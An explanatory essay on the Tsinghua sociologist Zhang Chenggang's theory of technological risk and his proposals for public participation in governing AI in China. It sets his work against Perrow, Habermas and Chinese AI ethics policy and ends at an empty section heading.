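# Zhang Chenggang on AI ethics and technology governance in China

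## Zhang's career and theory of technological risk

Zhang Chenggang (张成岗) is a professor of sociology at Tsinghua University in Beijing who studies how modern societies produce technological risk and how they might govern it. He writes mostly in Chinese, and much of his recent work concerns artificial intelligence. In 2018 and 2019 he published articles on AI's risks and the public's share of responsibility for them, and in a 2024 article he and Pan Lu proposed that the people affected by AI should help write its ethical rules. The underlying ideas predate his interest in AI and go back at least to a 2007 article, in which he argued that risk is a normal part of how modern technology works and that more technology will not eliminate it.

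Zhang has taught at Tsinghua since 2002 and now directs the Center for Social Innovation and Risk Management in its School of Social Sciences, according to Tsinghua University's staff profile, *Zhang Chenggang*. According to the author's note to the 2007 article, he was born in 1973, comes from Shijiazhuang in Hebei province, and was by then an associate professor with a doctorate at Tsinghua's centre for science, technology and society. The sociology department's staff list (Tsinghua University's *师资力量*) gives his current fields as the sociology of technology, social governance and policy, risk and disaster, science and technology strategy, and the ethics of emerging technology.

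Science, technology and society (STS) is the study of how science and technology shape society and vice versa. It took form in Europe and North America in the 1960s and 1970s. *Translating STS in China* (Santos, Sharif and Xing, 2023) describes its early scholars as treating science as a practice with a history and a social setting rather than a finished stock of truths. In China, the field grew out of "dialectics of nature", a discipline named after an unfinished book by Friedrich Engels. This discipline gave the Communist Party a Marxist philosophy of science and, Santos and colleagues write, a tool for controlling scientists. From 1981, every postgraduate in science, engineering, agriculture or medicine had to take a course in it. Tsinghua's research unit for the dialectics of nature founded the country's first STS institute in 1985, which lasted until 2018.

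Engels had warned in that same book that nature takes its revenge for each human victory over it, so when Zhang wrote about the mastery of nature in 2007, the subject was already a standard part of the Chinese curriculum. But Zhang's reference list consists almost entirely of Western philosophers, historians and sociologists of technology, and does not include Engels.

Social governance (社会治理) is the Chinese policy term for the state managing public affairs together with firms, organisations and citizens. Chen (2019), in *“社会”的兴起与中国社会治理变革*, traces the official term through forty years of reform, from "comprehensive governance" to "social management" to "social governance", as the state gave up some power to markets and, gradually, to society. The partners have unequal roles in the formula that the Party's Central Committee restated in October 2019, under which Party committees lead, government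 is responsible, the public takes part, and science and technology provide support.

Modernity is the form of society that grew with science, industry and the aim of controlling nature. Brey (2003), in *Theorizing Modernity and Technology*, separates theories of modernity that focus on culture and knowledge, which usually date its start to the fifteenth or sixteenth century, from those that focus on institutions such as capitalism and industry, which tend to date it to the eighteenth. Zhang's 2007 argument leans towards the first group, because he blames technological risk on a way of thinking about nature.

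### Risk as a latent disaster

Zhang (2007) bases his argument in *A Reflection on the Paradox of Technological Risk in the Context of Modernity* on a definition of technological risk as a technological disaster that is latent in a system and has not yet happened. A disaster is that risk come true. Engineers usually use "risk" to mean roughly the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, which good design can reduce towards zero. Risk in Zhang's sense is either present or absent, and he writes in the English abstract that it is "not abnormal".

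According to the article's two abstracts, risk is inevitable in modern technical systems because they are tightly coupled and complex. People who think in dualist terms respond with more technology and end up going in a circle. Zhang argues that technical practice rests on a view of nature as something to control and own, and that technological risk reverses this relation by putting people under nature's control. In the Chinese abstract, titled *技术风险的现代性反思*, Zhang also proposes a solution, which is a harmonious relation between people and nature mediated by technical systems.

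The theory relies mainly on two concepts, coupling and complexity. Coupling refers to how much slack a system has. In a loosely coupled operation, such as a university, a missed step can usually wait until next week. In a tightly coupled one, each process immediately triggers the next in a fixed order, with little spare time or material in between. Complexity refers to how many parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see.

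The accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, had both. Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of its second reactor stopped. The turbine and the reactor shut down automatically within seconds. Rising pressure in the reactor's cooling circuit had opened a relief valve, which then stuck open. A light on the control panel went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Backup pumps started, but maintenance workers had left the valves on their pipes shut. Coolant was escaping, yet the gauge the operators relied on showed too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. More than two hours passed before anyone stopped the leak, and about half of the core melted. Each fault was unremarkable, and a competent crew with an hour to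 think could have dealt with any one of them on its own.

### Are accidents normal?

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a general theory from the events of that morning. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he argued that in a system that is both complex and tightly coupled, small failures will eventually combine in unforeseen ways and spread faster than anyone can understand them. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, even if they are rare. In his view, better management could not solve the problem, because complexity requires operators who are free to investigate and improvise, while tight coupling leaves time only for drilled obedience to a central plan, and no organisation can do both at once. He concluded that societies should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons, but tolerate and improve such things as chemical plants and air travel.

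Zhang's claim about coupling is very close to Perrow's, including the remark that risk is not abnormal. The 2007 article's references don't include Perrow, but they do include an engineering ethics textbook by Harris, Pritchard and Rabins that explains Perrow's two properties, so Zhang may have got the idea from it.

The best-known reply to Perrow came from Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts at the University of California, Berkeley. From the mid-1980s they spent long periods with organisations that ran dangerous, tightly coupled systems but hardly ever had a serious accident: American air traffic control, a nuclear power station and the Navy's aircraft carriers. They called these high-reliability organisations. On a carrier, crews launch and land aircraft within a minute or so of each other on a moving deck, next to fuel and weapons, and many of the crew are barely out of school.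 The researchers found that command followed rank in quiet hours, but when the pace rose, authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem, and even the most junior sailor on the deck could stop a landing. These organisations could therefore switch between central control and local judgement, which Perrow had thought impossible. They also trained constantly, kept spare staff and parts, and rewarded sailors who reported their own mistakes.

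One weakness of the Berkeley group's reply is that the group picked organisations with good records and then described what they did, but a good record may be luck. The political scientist Scott Sagan tested this in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) on American nuclear weapons, which had never gone off by accident. In the archives he found a long run of near misses, several of them during the Cuban missile crisis, and he sided with Perrow. But Perrow's theory is hard to disprove, because if a plant runs for forty years without a disaster, a defender of the theory can always answer that the disaster has not come yet.

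Many accidents fall outside this dispute. Perrow did not count the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 as a normal accident, because someone had foreseen it. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer, had tried to persuade NASA that the launch was unsafe, but NASA went ahead. The disaster is still often used as an example of unavoidable failure, and an essay at The Society Pages describes parts of the story as patterns of error that are almost inevitable in complex systems. Two other works imply that "inevitable" is too simple a word. Chapman (2005), in *Predicting technological disasters*, goes further than Perrow and argues that technological disasters in general are potentially predictable, but that we need a fuller understanding of the hazards inside complex systems. *Technology, Complexity, and Risk*, by Burns and Machado, focuses on how particular institutions and individuals make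 accidents more or less likely.

This affects Zhang's argument less than one might expect, because Zhang defines a risk as a disaster that has not happened. By that definition, a carrier deck with a spotless record is still full of risk, and no amount of good practice could count against the claim that risk is inevitable. But a loosely coupled operation such as a mine also holds latent disasters by that definition, so tight coupling explains nothing. For coupling to matter, Zhang needs Perrow's stronger claim that the latent disasters in complex, tightly coupled systems will eventually happen. The evidence supports that claim much better for some organisations than for others. A more careful premise would be that coupling and complexity raise the danger and make it harder to foresee, but that much also depends on how an organisation works.

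### The circle and the view of nature

Zhang holds that if risk comes with the system, adding alarms and backups, as an engineer naturally would, only looks like progress. He writes in the Chinese abstract that dualist thinking leads to a circle in which people depend on technology to solve the problems of technology. He does not say there which dualism he means, but given what follows about nature, it is most likely the division between human beings who act and a natural world that is merely their material.

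A safety device caused the October 1966 accident at the Fermi nuclear reactor near Detroit, an example Perrow also used. The designers had added metal plates at the bottom of the vessel late in the project, and a piece came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, so some of the fuel melted. Ou and He (2016), in *论技术理性与现代技术风险*, describe the same pattern across a whole society. They write that modern technological risk hides a vast system in which people use risky technology to control technological risk, and that established methods of risk assessment fail when applied to it. Like Zhang, they trace this to a turn from obeying nature to controlling it, and they recommend that people learn to live with risk.

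A single reactor is not enough to show that Zhang's circle holds in general. Commercial flying is far safer per journey than it was in the 1970s, and much of the gain came from technical additions such as collision warnings, ground-proximity alarms and better engines. Each brought new ways to fail, but together they caused far fewer failures than they prevented. Zhang's circle applies only where a remedy creates about as much danger as it removes, which has to be judged separately for each technology.

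Zhang might answer that counting crashes misses the point, since he is mainly criticizing the attitude that makes "add another device" seem the only possible response. He writes that modernity has developed alongside the human effort to control and possess nature. In support, he cites Carolyn Merchant's *The Death of Nature*, a history of how European thinkers came to see nature as a machine instead of a living body, and how this view made exploiting it seem permissible. He also cites William Leiss's *The Domination of Nature* and Jacques Ellul's *The Technological Society*.

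Zhang then makes the reversal that gives the article its "paradox", writing that contemporary technological risk ironically reflects nature's control and possession of human beings. In plainer terms, people who harness a natural force must then arrange their lives around it. The literal claim is odd, since nature has no plans. About 140,000 people left the area around Three Mile Island in the days after the accident because of a process that engineers had started in order to control it.

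There are two reasons to doubt that nature now controls us "in return". First, people in the fourteenth century were more at the mercy of harvests and plague than any resident of Pennsylvania has ever been, so if nature does control us, it does so less than it did before we tried to control it. Second, Leiss, one of Zhang's own sources, argued that the mastery of nature has largely been a matter of some people using nature to hold power over others. The families who fled Three Mile Island had not designed the reactor or chosen its site. Saying that "humanity" tried to control nature and now suffers for it hides the difference between the people who made the decision and those who lived nearby.

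Zhang's 2007 remedy, harmony between people and nature, does not address that difference. Technical systems are meant to mediate this harmony, so he is clearly not asking anyone to give up technology. The abstract does not specify what a harmonious power station would look like or who would judge whether a station was harmonious.

Zhang (2020) returned to this circle in *灾害情境下的风险治理* ("Risk governance in the context of disaster"), an article about the coronavirus pandemic. He describes modernity as a process of making order that contains uncertainty about risk, and argues that actions meant to control a risk can create a wider one. He also calls risk a union of the real and the socially constructed, in an attempt to join two camps that Hara (2010) keeps apart in *技術システムの安全と組織理論*, a review of organisation theory. One camp takes the properties of a technical system as given, and the other holds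 that people construct them. Zhang's recommendations in 2020 are more practical than harmony. He argues that avoiding risk region by region no longer works against a global threat, so many different actors must coordinate, and that government should govern with some human warmth. He also wants emerging technologies to strengthen epidemic control. This last proposal is in tension with his 2007 article, where he treated relying on technology to fix technological problems as the mistake. The two are compatible if that wider group of actors controls the technology, which may well be what he intends.

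### Remaking public space

Zhang had already reframed the argument in a 2019 article, 文明演进中的技术、社会与现代性重构 ("Technology, society and the reconstruction of modernity in the evolution of civilisation"). He argued that technology and modernity construct each other, and that communicative rationality should remake the public space that technical rationality has narrowed.

Mutual construction is also the theme of *Modernity and Technology*, a collection by Misa, Brey and Feenberg, and Brey's chapter explains the idea. He writes that the mechanical clock, the printing press and the full-rigged ship helped to make the modern world, and that modern technologies are in turn shaped by the economy and culture that produced them. He complains that two groups of scholars have each studied only half of this relationship. In his account, theorists of modernity treat technology as a black box, often as a force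 that drives society by itself, while scholars of technology examine particular machines in great detail but describe society only vaguely.

Zhang's 2007 argument has some of the faults Brey finds in theories of modernity. It is about technology and nature in general, and the causes run mostly one way, from a modern view of nature to technical practice to risk. If technology and modernity shape each other, there are more ways to intervene. A society can then change its technologies by changing the institutions that govern them, without waiting for a new philosophy of nature.

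Technical rationality is reasoning that seeks only the most effective means to a given end. Max Weber saw its spread through offices, firms and laws as the mark of modern society, and he thought it freed people from tradition but shut them in an "iron cage" of bureaucracy. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, from whom the term "communicative rationality" comes, accepted much of this diagnosis but denied that it covered all of reason. In communicative rationality, people settle claims by giving each other reasons. On Brey's account of Habermas, technical or instrumental reason relates a subject to an object in order to control it, while communicative reason relates one subject to another in order to reach understanding. Habermas also argued that early modern Europe had a public sphere in which citizens debated common affairs, but that the state and large corporations later took over much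 of its work, and that the logic of administration and markets spread into the rest of life.

For example, if officials deciding where to build a reactor look only for the cheapest design that meets a safety limit, residents have nothing to contribute, since they know less about reactors than the engineers do. But if officials also ask whether the region needs the plant, who should bear the danger and what would count as safe enough, the residents' reasons are as good as anyone's.

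This changes the remedy. In 2007 Zhang located the problem in the relation between people and nature, but by 2019 he also located it in relations among people, which partly answers Leiss's point about who holds power over whom. The change also offers a way out of the circle, because public argument is a response to technological risk that is not itself another device. Finally, it gives citizens a role in Zhang's theory, without which his later claims about public responsibility for AI would have little basis.

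It is less clear whether argument would make technology safer. Before the Challenger launch, Boisjoly gave his reasons for objecting to people able to understand them, but the shuttle flew anyway because nothing obliged them to act. The carrier crews, who did better, had a rule that an objection from even the most junior sailor stops the landing. A public space meant to reduce risk would presumably need something similar, so that an objection holds up a project until someone answers it.

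Habermas's public sphere also drew its strength from its independence from the state. In the Chinese formula of social governance, the public participates under the leadership of Party committees, so citizens who object to a technology the Party has decided to promote are arguing with the body that convened the discussion.

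## AI risk, social order and public responsibility

Zhang turned to artificial intelligence in 2018, when he published 人工智能时代:技术发展、风险挑战与秩序重构 ("The age of artificial intelligence: technological development, risk challenges and the reconstruction of order") in the May issue of Nanjing Social Sciences. The title alone shows that he connected AI's risks with a need to rebuild order, but not which risks he had in mind, how he would rebuild order or whether he expected people to lose control of AI. The word 秩序 ("order") can refer to public order, to how a society divides work and income, or to the ranking of people above machines. Zhang also used 重构 ("reconstruction") in the titles of two other articles, from 2018 and 2019, about modernity, so he may have meant something broader than public order.

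In the abstract of *第四次革命* ("The fourth revolution"), Zhang Zhengqing and Zhang Chenggang (2018) argue that AI ethics, which then lacked settled rules, can borrow from the information ethics of the philosopher Luciano Floridi. Floridi counts computing as the fourth revolution in which humans lost a special place in the world, after those of Copernicus, Darwin and Freud.

The two Zhangs write that a new problem of autonomy arises in "third-order" technical systems. Floridi sorts technologies by what stands on either side of them. An axe stands between a person and a tree, and a screwdriver between a person and a screw, which is itself technology. A third-order system has technology on both sides, as when one trading program buys shares from another, and people are no longer part of the loop. According to the abstract, interfaces and protocols become more important in such systems. An interface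 is where a person reads or steers a machine, while a protocol is the rules by which machines exchange signals. Presumably the worry is that people have fewer places to step in as more of the work runs through protocols.

In early 2018 this was a fairly specialised concern, and a public chatbot that could write a passable essay was more than four years away. By December 2024, China had 249 million users of generative AI, according to China Youth Daily's editor's note to an essay by Hu (2025). AI agents now run other programs and hand work to one another, so third-order systems are common. The Chinese debate has changed too. In July 2026, Yang Qingfeng and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University published a report on risk and ethics in the age of "superintelligence", *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对*. The same month, People's Daily interviewed the Tsinghua policy scholar Xue Lan about AI's challenge to human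 agency, and the newsletter Pekingnology (2026) translated the interview.

Some scholars think talk of losing control misses the real problem. Cugurullo (2026), a geographer at Trinity College Dublin whose article appeared in Chinese as *人工智能的隐晦政治*, calls uncontrollable AI a myth. He argues that a few powerful parties control the technology through undemocratic decisions, and that citizens should be able to steer its development or stop it from the start. But a firm can control who gets an AI system without being able to predict what the system will do. Similarly, the company that ran Three Mile Island owned the reactor and decided how to operate it, yet its staff did not know during the accident that a valve was open.

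The two Zhangs conclude that AI ethics should adopt a new principle of moral agency and, in practice, put responsibility first. Floridi and Jeff Sanders argued in 2004 that a program can be a source of moral harm, and that people may correct or delete it, but that it isn't responsible for the harm because it has no intentions. If they are right, people must bear the responsibility, and in 2019 Zhang asked how much of it the public should bear.

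### Two readings of one phrase

Zhang's four-page article 人工智能的社会治理:构建公众从"被负责任"到"负责任"的理论通道 appeared in the September 2019 issue of Forum on Science and Technology in China. The title translates roughly as "The social governance of AI: building a theoretical channel for the public from 被负责任 to 负责任". The phrase 负责任 means to be responsible, or to take responsibility. The phrase 被负责任 adds the passive marker 被 to an expression that does not normally have a passive, and its meaning is unclear from the title alone.

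It could mean that officials, engineers and companies take responsibility for the public. They decide what is safe, much as an old-fashioned doctor decides for a patient, and the public is expected to trust them. The channel would then take the public from being looked after to sharing in the decisions.

It could also mean that someone makes the public bear responsibility. Around 2009, Chinese internet users began putting 被 in front of verbs that cannot be passive, to mock claims others made on their behalf. When graduates discovered that their universities had recorded them as employed, they said they had "been employed" (被就业). On this pattern, a person who is 被负责任 is responsible because someone else has declared it. The channel would then lead from an imposed burden to a responsibility that people accept and can act on.

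The satirical pattern was so familiar by 2019 that many readers would probably have thought of citizens burdened with duties they never agreed to. But the contrast between passive and active fits a public that others look after just as well. The difference matters in practice, because a government can respond to the second problem by giving citizens more duties, which would make the first worse.

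Three cases help to distinguish Zhang's goal from things that resemble it. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had detected her more than five seconds earlier but kept changing its classification of her, and Uber had set the car's built-in emergency braking to switch off whenever the software was driving. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber but charged Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, who had been streaming a television programme. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Vasquez was at fault, but she also bore the risk of a design she had no say in.

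Chinese cities hold public hearings before they raise the price of services such as water. Residents speak at these hearings but have little influence, and the price goes up so reliably that people joke that every hearing ends in a rise (逢听必涨).

Whichever reading of Zhang's phrase is right, a public that is responsible in the active sense would need both a say and a duty, something like a jury in a criminal trial. The court cannot simply ignore the jury's verdict, and in return jurors must attend, listen to both sides and decide on the evidence.

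### Responsibility without knowledge or power

Aristotle held that people do not deserve blame for what they do under force, or in ignorance that is not their own fault. Most members of the public do not know how an AI system works and cannot change it, so on his view it makes little sense to blame them when it does harm. They may still have duties, such as not sharing a video they know is fake. They may also have a duty to take part in decisions about future systems, but only if those decisions are open to them.

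*Deep Learning Meets Deep Democracy* (2022), by Buhmann and Fieseler, calls for well-informed public debate about the goals and means of AI, but warns that the technology's opacity and the knowledge gap between experts and citizens undermine such debate. Jurors also start out knowing little about a case, and courts help them by giving them time and making witnesses answer questions. With AI, even the engineers sometimes cannot explain a particular output. But a citizen judging whether a hospital should use AI to sort its patients mainly needs to know how often the system makes mistakes, which patients they harm and what the alternative is. People can measure all of this without understanding how the model works internally.

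The lack of power is harder to fix. Mei Lirun (2023), in *人工智能企业的权力生产及其政治影响*, argues that AI companies gain power from their data and algorithms, and from providing technical help to the state, until they may rival it. Algorithms make mistakes, nobody can see inside them and each party can blame the next, so those who hold power can avoid responsibility for how it is used. Mei focuses on government accountability, but the argument applies more strongly to ordinary users, who have no part in writing or buying the algorithms.

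Official policy gave the public a share of responsibility before Zhang's article appeared. In June 2019 the government's expert committee on AI governance, the 国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会 (2019), issued eight principles, including "shared responsibility" (共担责任). This principle calls for an accountability system that sets out the responsibilities of developers, users and those on the receiving end of AI. It also says that people have a right to know and must be told about possible risks and effects. Another principle gives people some choice over their personal data, including a way to withdraw permission. The document also lists the public among the parties that should "interact" in governing AI, but it states no power for the public to reject a system. The principles go some way towards giving the public the knowledge it needs, but do much less to give it power.

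### What the public might add

A survey by Zhang Xueyi, Zhou Zhou and Zheng Yuhan of Southeast University in Nanjing gives some idea of the values people would bring to such decisions. Their 2025 paper, *公众人工智能价值敏感性的测度解析* ("Measuring the public's value sensitivity to AI"), uses 1,052 valid responses to a 2023 online questionnaire. Respondents rated the importance of nine values, with 5 as the top score. The averages all fell between 3.48 and 3.79, so on average people gave the values nearly equal weight.

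The researchers took their ranking from a statistical model instead. It treats each person's "value sensitivity" as a hidden quantity that the nine ratings influence. Three further answers, on how widespread, important and lasting the respondent thinks these values are, serve to measure it. The researchers then ordered the nine values by how strongly each rating predicted the hidden quantity:

| Place | Value |
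|---|---|
| 1 | Transparency |
| 2 | Algorithmic fairness |
| 3 | Protection of jobs |
| 4 | Clear attribution of responsibility |
| 5 | Human agency |
| 6 | Emotional balance |
| 7 | Keeping AI's aims in line with human morals |
| No significant effect | Information security; protection of the environment |

This ranking reflects how well each value distinguishes sensitive people from insensitive ones. The researchers read it as a list of what the public cares about most, which is not quite the same. If everyone in the sample cared intensely about information security, they would all give it the same high rating, and it would drop out of the ranking. So the survey does not show that Chinese people are relaxed about their data. The researchers suggest that better government protection may have eased the worry, yet they explain the high sensitivity of people over 55 partly by that group's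 concern for personal data.

The team combined several sampling methods, including convenience sampling and snowball sampling, in which respondents recruit people they know. These methods cannot guarantee that the result represents the public, although the team says it does. Sensitivity was higher among respondents under 18 or over 55 than among those in between, and it rose with education. It did not differ significantly between men and women, or between people inside and outside AI-related work.

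The result for jobs is the most useful one for Zhang's case. Before seeing the data, the researchers sorted the values into three tiers and put employment in the lowest, as a matter of livelihood rather than ethics, but it came third in the respondents' ratings. None of the eight official principles of 2019 is specifically about employment. This suggests that the public would press a concern to which experts give less weight. However, the respondents were rating a list that experts had written, and if they could add their own items, they might raise concerns that the Southeast University researchers had not considered.

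Xue Lan, in a speech translated in Pekingnology's *Xue Lan on AI Governance* (2026), describes the generally positive Chinese attitude to AI as an advantage for adopting and developing it. People can welcome AI and still want to know how it reaches decisions about them, but a government mainly interested in adoption has less reason to find out whether they do.

### Zheng Yongnian's doubts about the public

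Zheng Yongnian (2025), a political scientist at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, fears that the public is becoming less able to judge anything. In *人工智能时代的社会秩序* ("Social order in the age of artificial intelligence") he coins the term 人工智残, a pun on the Chinese for "artificial intelligence" that he translates as "artificial ignorance". It refers to the harm people do to their own intelligence through unrestrained use of AI-related tools, among which he includes social media. Zheng argues that the heaviest users of technology suffer the most harm to their minds, whereas writers on digital inequality usually worry about people without access to it.

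Zheng blames how power over AI is distributed. A few companies in a few countries have the technical ability, governments and platforms control its use, and online celebrities capture most of the commercial benefit. The users at the bottom are isolated individuals who follow the crowd. He compares this to a society of shepherds, sheepdogs and sheep in which AI is the sheepdog, and asks whether the dog might one day rule the shepherd. In an earlier book, he argued that the Chinese internet empowered both government and society. He now thinks the gains from AI are too unequal for it to do the same.

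Zheng presents all this as a first discussion of the problem and does not measure anyone's intelligence. Many of his examples concern online celebrities and their followers, who predate generative AI. His worry is common. Wang Meihua (2026), in the People's Daily column *如果AI代替我们来思考* ("If AI thinks for us"), compares thinking to a muscle that needs exercise. The worry also has some experimental support. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave high-school students in Turkey access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary chat version did much better in practice, but after the researchers took it away, they did 17 per cent worse than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm. Careless use can therefore weaken learning, but the effect depends heavily on the tool's design, and students, parents and teachers could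 have a say in that.

Zheng gives the central role to government. He cites Thomas Hobbes, who argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people need a strong authority to escape anarchy, and suggests that the online world may also need order first and democracy later. He argues that government should define and restrain irrational and hateful speech, make platforms police their content, monitor the internet with them, and reform education so that people learn to reason. He considers government more public-minded than platforms, though he admits that it makes mistakes and warns it against enforcing rules selectively.

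If people reason as badly as Zheng believes, that may be partly because nobody gives them anything to decide, though it also makes asking them to share responsibility for AI seem unwise. In the 1830s, Alexis de Tocqueville similarly argued that American juries educated the jurors, though he was not sure they did the litigants much good. Zheng's order of events leaves little room for that kind of practice, and it lets officials decide which objections to a technology count as irrational. Zheng also wants government and platforms to use AI to detect dangerous speech early, which is the reliance on technology to solve technology's problems that Zhang criticized in 2007.

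## Participatory ethical regulation and Chinese AI policy

Zheng wants the government to restore order before the public gets much of a say. In *Participatory ethical regulations*, Zhang and Pan (2024) want the groups with a stake in AI to help make its ethical rules. Pan Lu works at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences. The article appeared in the Bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which publishes both research and policy advice.

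The Chinese name for the proposal is 参与式伦理规约. The last word, 规约, means a rule that is partly an agreement. English has no exact match, which may be why the journal's English title uses "regulations" and its English abstract uses "norms". A regulation binds people whether or not they accept it, while a norm depends largely on their acceptance. The idea seems to be that people who help write a rule have more reason to keep it.

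According to the abstract, participatory ethical regulation involves many parties, interaction between them, and an open process. Interaction presumably means that the parties respond to one another instead of each sending in an opinion. "Open" may have the meaning used by Stephen Ward and Herman Wasserman, whose paper on media ethics is among the article's references. They call an ethics "closed" when a profession writes it for its own members and "open" when outsiders can criticise and change it. An AI company's internal code would be closed in this sense. The article also cites Habermas, and its proposal puts Zhang's earlier interest in communicative rationality to practical use.

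Zhang and Pan write that participatory ethical regulation makes governance fairer and more efficient, balances the parties' rights, shares out responsibility and helps ethical rules and innovation advance together. The gain in efficiency is the most doubtful of these, since a rule with more authors usually takes longer to write, though it may save time later if objections come up before anyone has bought the system. In *Public participation in the ethical governance of science and technology*, Wang and Zhai (2025) are more specific about what counts as participation. They write that the concept has come to stress a broad and representative public and participation with some depth.

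The framework has three parts (principles, boundaries and pathways) and addresses technological, cultural, economic and social risks. The abstract does not list the principles, specify the boundaries or define the four kinds of risk. It discusses AI in general and does not treat generative AI or large models separately. Three of the Chinese papers in the reference list are about generative AI, including two about its data risks.

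### An invented hospital

Suppose a city hospital wants a language model, instead of a nurse, to question patients arriving in the emergency department and rank them by urgency. This example shows what the four risks might be. The model could mistake a heart attack for indigestion (a technological risk), or give a low rank to people who play down their pain or describe it in dialect (a cultural risk). The hospital could dismiss its triage nurses and then depend on one supplier's prices (an economic risk), and old people who struggle with the screen could wait longest (a social risk). Engineers would probably check for missed heart attacks without being asked. A nurse or a patient is more likely to think of the problems with dialect and the screen, which is a good practical reason to consult them.

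A strong version of participatory ethical regulation might then look like this:

| Stage | Who takes part | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Before purchase | Patients, triage nurses, doctors, managers | Reject the model |
| Writing the rules | The same people, the supplier, a lawyer | Set limits, such as a nurse seeing everyone with chest pain |
| Trial | Nurses, and patients who have agreed | Overrule a ranking; leave the trial |
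| Review every three months | The original group and an outside statistician | Read the errors by age and dialect; change the rules; end the trial |
| After a serious error | The patient, the hospital, the supplier | Get an explanation, and compensation from a party named in advance |

A much weaker version would also fit the abstract. The hospital could invite the same people to a meeting, let them talk, and buy the model regardless of what they said. Many parties would still have taken part and interacted in an open process.

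In *Varieties of Participation in Complex Governance* (2006), which Zhang and Pan cite, the political scientist Archon Fung offers a way to distinguish the two versions. He asks who participates, how they communicate and decide, and how the result binds those in authority. Participants can range from officials and experts, through representatives of interest groups and citizens chosen by lot, to anyone who turns up. They may only listen, or they may state a preference, bargain or deliberate. Their participation may have no effect beyond what they personally learn, or they may advise, share power or decide outright.

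Zhang and Pan partly answer the first question. They want many parties to take part, but the abstract does not specify how to choose them, and a panel of volunteers would probably have more retired people and fewer night-shift workers than there are among the emergency department's patients. "Interaction" is a rough answer to the second question. On the third, the abstract offers only a "balance of rights", which could mean a shared decision or a right to be heard. Fung did not think more power is always better, and a hospital could reasonably treat patients' views on the wording of the questions as advice. But if patients can only advise on whether to use the model at all, they share responsibility for a decision someone else makes, which is the problem Zhang's 2019 title seems to raise.

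### The recommendations and the rules

Zhang and Pan end by recommending legislation, a system of ethical assessment that changes as AI does, more education and training together with international cooperation, and a "sandbox mechanism" for testing regulations.

Most of this was already official policy. In March 2022 the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued opinions on science and technology ethics governance (科技伦理治理), the Chinese policy term for the rules, committees and reviews that keep research and technology within ethical limits. The opinions call on government to adjust ethical norms as technology changes, make ethics part of university courses, join in global governance and study ethics legislation for AI. They also encourage "reasonable" participation by stakeholders and the public. In the same journal as the 2024 article, *人工智能伦理问题的现状分析与对策*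 (Zhang Zhaoxiang, Zhang Jiyu and Tan Tieniu, 2021) had already proposed a similar list of measures, covering education, ethical norms, technical support, law and international cooperation. Similarities between later rules and the 2024 article are therefore not evidence that officials drew on it. The article's own contribution is to make participation the organising idea and to add the sandbox.

The call for legislation came at an awkward time, because the State Council had put a draft AI law on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it off the plan for 2025. Instead, the legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, adding an article under which the state is to improve ethical norms for AI and strengthen risk monitoring. In *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开*, Wang Yi (2026) complains that China's AI rules are still scattered across separate laws, with gaps and duplicate supervision,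 and wants a single law whose purpose is to build trust. According to Sun Xiaoxia's *中国人工智能立法* (2026), by June 2026 the government had committed to drafting one.

Sun, a legal scholar at Zhejiang University, thinks a law should not start from a list of risks, as Zhang and Pan's framework appears to. He separates what a system can do (能) from how well it understands and judges (智), and argues that the danger comes from a mismatch between these and the task. A fluent model with poor judgement does little harm in a game but a lot in a hospital, so in medicine he wants strict standards for both ability and judgement. Sun's approach is a better guide for the invented hospital than a list of four risks, but someone still has to decide how much judgement triage requires. The nurses who do it now would know more about that than a legislator.

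The existing rules have the most force in ethical assessment. Trial measures that took effect in December 2023 require an ethics review committee to have at least seven members, including scientific peers, specialists in fields such as ethics and law, both men and women, and people from outside the institution. Approval requires two-thirds of the members present, and the committee normally checks on approved work at least once a year. A trial of the triage model would probably need the committee's approval, though routine use afterwards might not. In August 2025 the industry ministry published draft measures for comment that would adapt this kind of review to AI.

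These committees clearly have the kind of power Fung asks about, because they can stop a project, but their membership is narrow. The measures allow the outside member to be a patient but do not require it. Zhang and Pan, by contrast, want broad membership but do not specify how much power the members would have. The obvious remedy is to give patients and nurses seats and votes on these committees.

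Another paper in Zhang and Pan's references shows why an ethics board's membership matters. Ruth Malone and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, worked with residents of an inner-city neighbourhood to plan a study of how local shops sold cigarettes. The university's ethics board refused to approve it. Malone's group argued that such boards sometimes protect the institution's power at the community's expense. A board of experts may also be right to refuse what a community wants, but the residents had no vote in this decision.

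Yearly checks may be too infrequent for a language model. A supplier can replace the model between checks, and the hospital's rules would then apply to a system that nobody on the committee has tested. For generative AI, "dynamic" assessment would have to include at least a new test after each major update.

The interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services that providers offer to the public in mainland China. They would probably apply if patients typed into the triage model themselves, but probably not if only the hospital's own staff used it. Providers must set up a channel for complaints, and users can also complain to the authorities, which gives people a say after something has gone wrong. The public could also comment on the draft in April 2023. The draft required generated content to be true and accurate, while the milder final version requires providers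 to take effective steps to make it more accurate and reliable. Public comments may have contributed to this change, but companies had the most to gain from it and the most staff available to submit comments.

Yan Hongxiu and Yang Yingyu (2024), in *生成式人工智能时代的使用者伦理研究*, find that debate about the ethics of generative AI concentrates on companies and the state and neglects users. Unlike Zhang and Pan, they respond by asking which ethical rules users should set for themselves and follow.

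Individual users get the most generous treatment in the *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (新一代人工智能伦理规范, 2021). People may refuse an AI service, leave it at any time or halt the system, and suppliers should offer alternatives to vulnerable groups where needed. However, the norms carry no penalties of their own, and the right to refuse doesn't give users a say in the rules. For example, a patient who refuses to be assessed by an AI triage model may have to wait longer, while the model continues to rank other patients.

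### Trying out the rules

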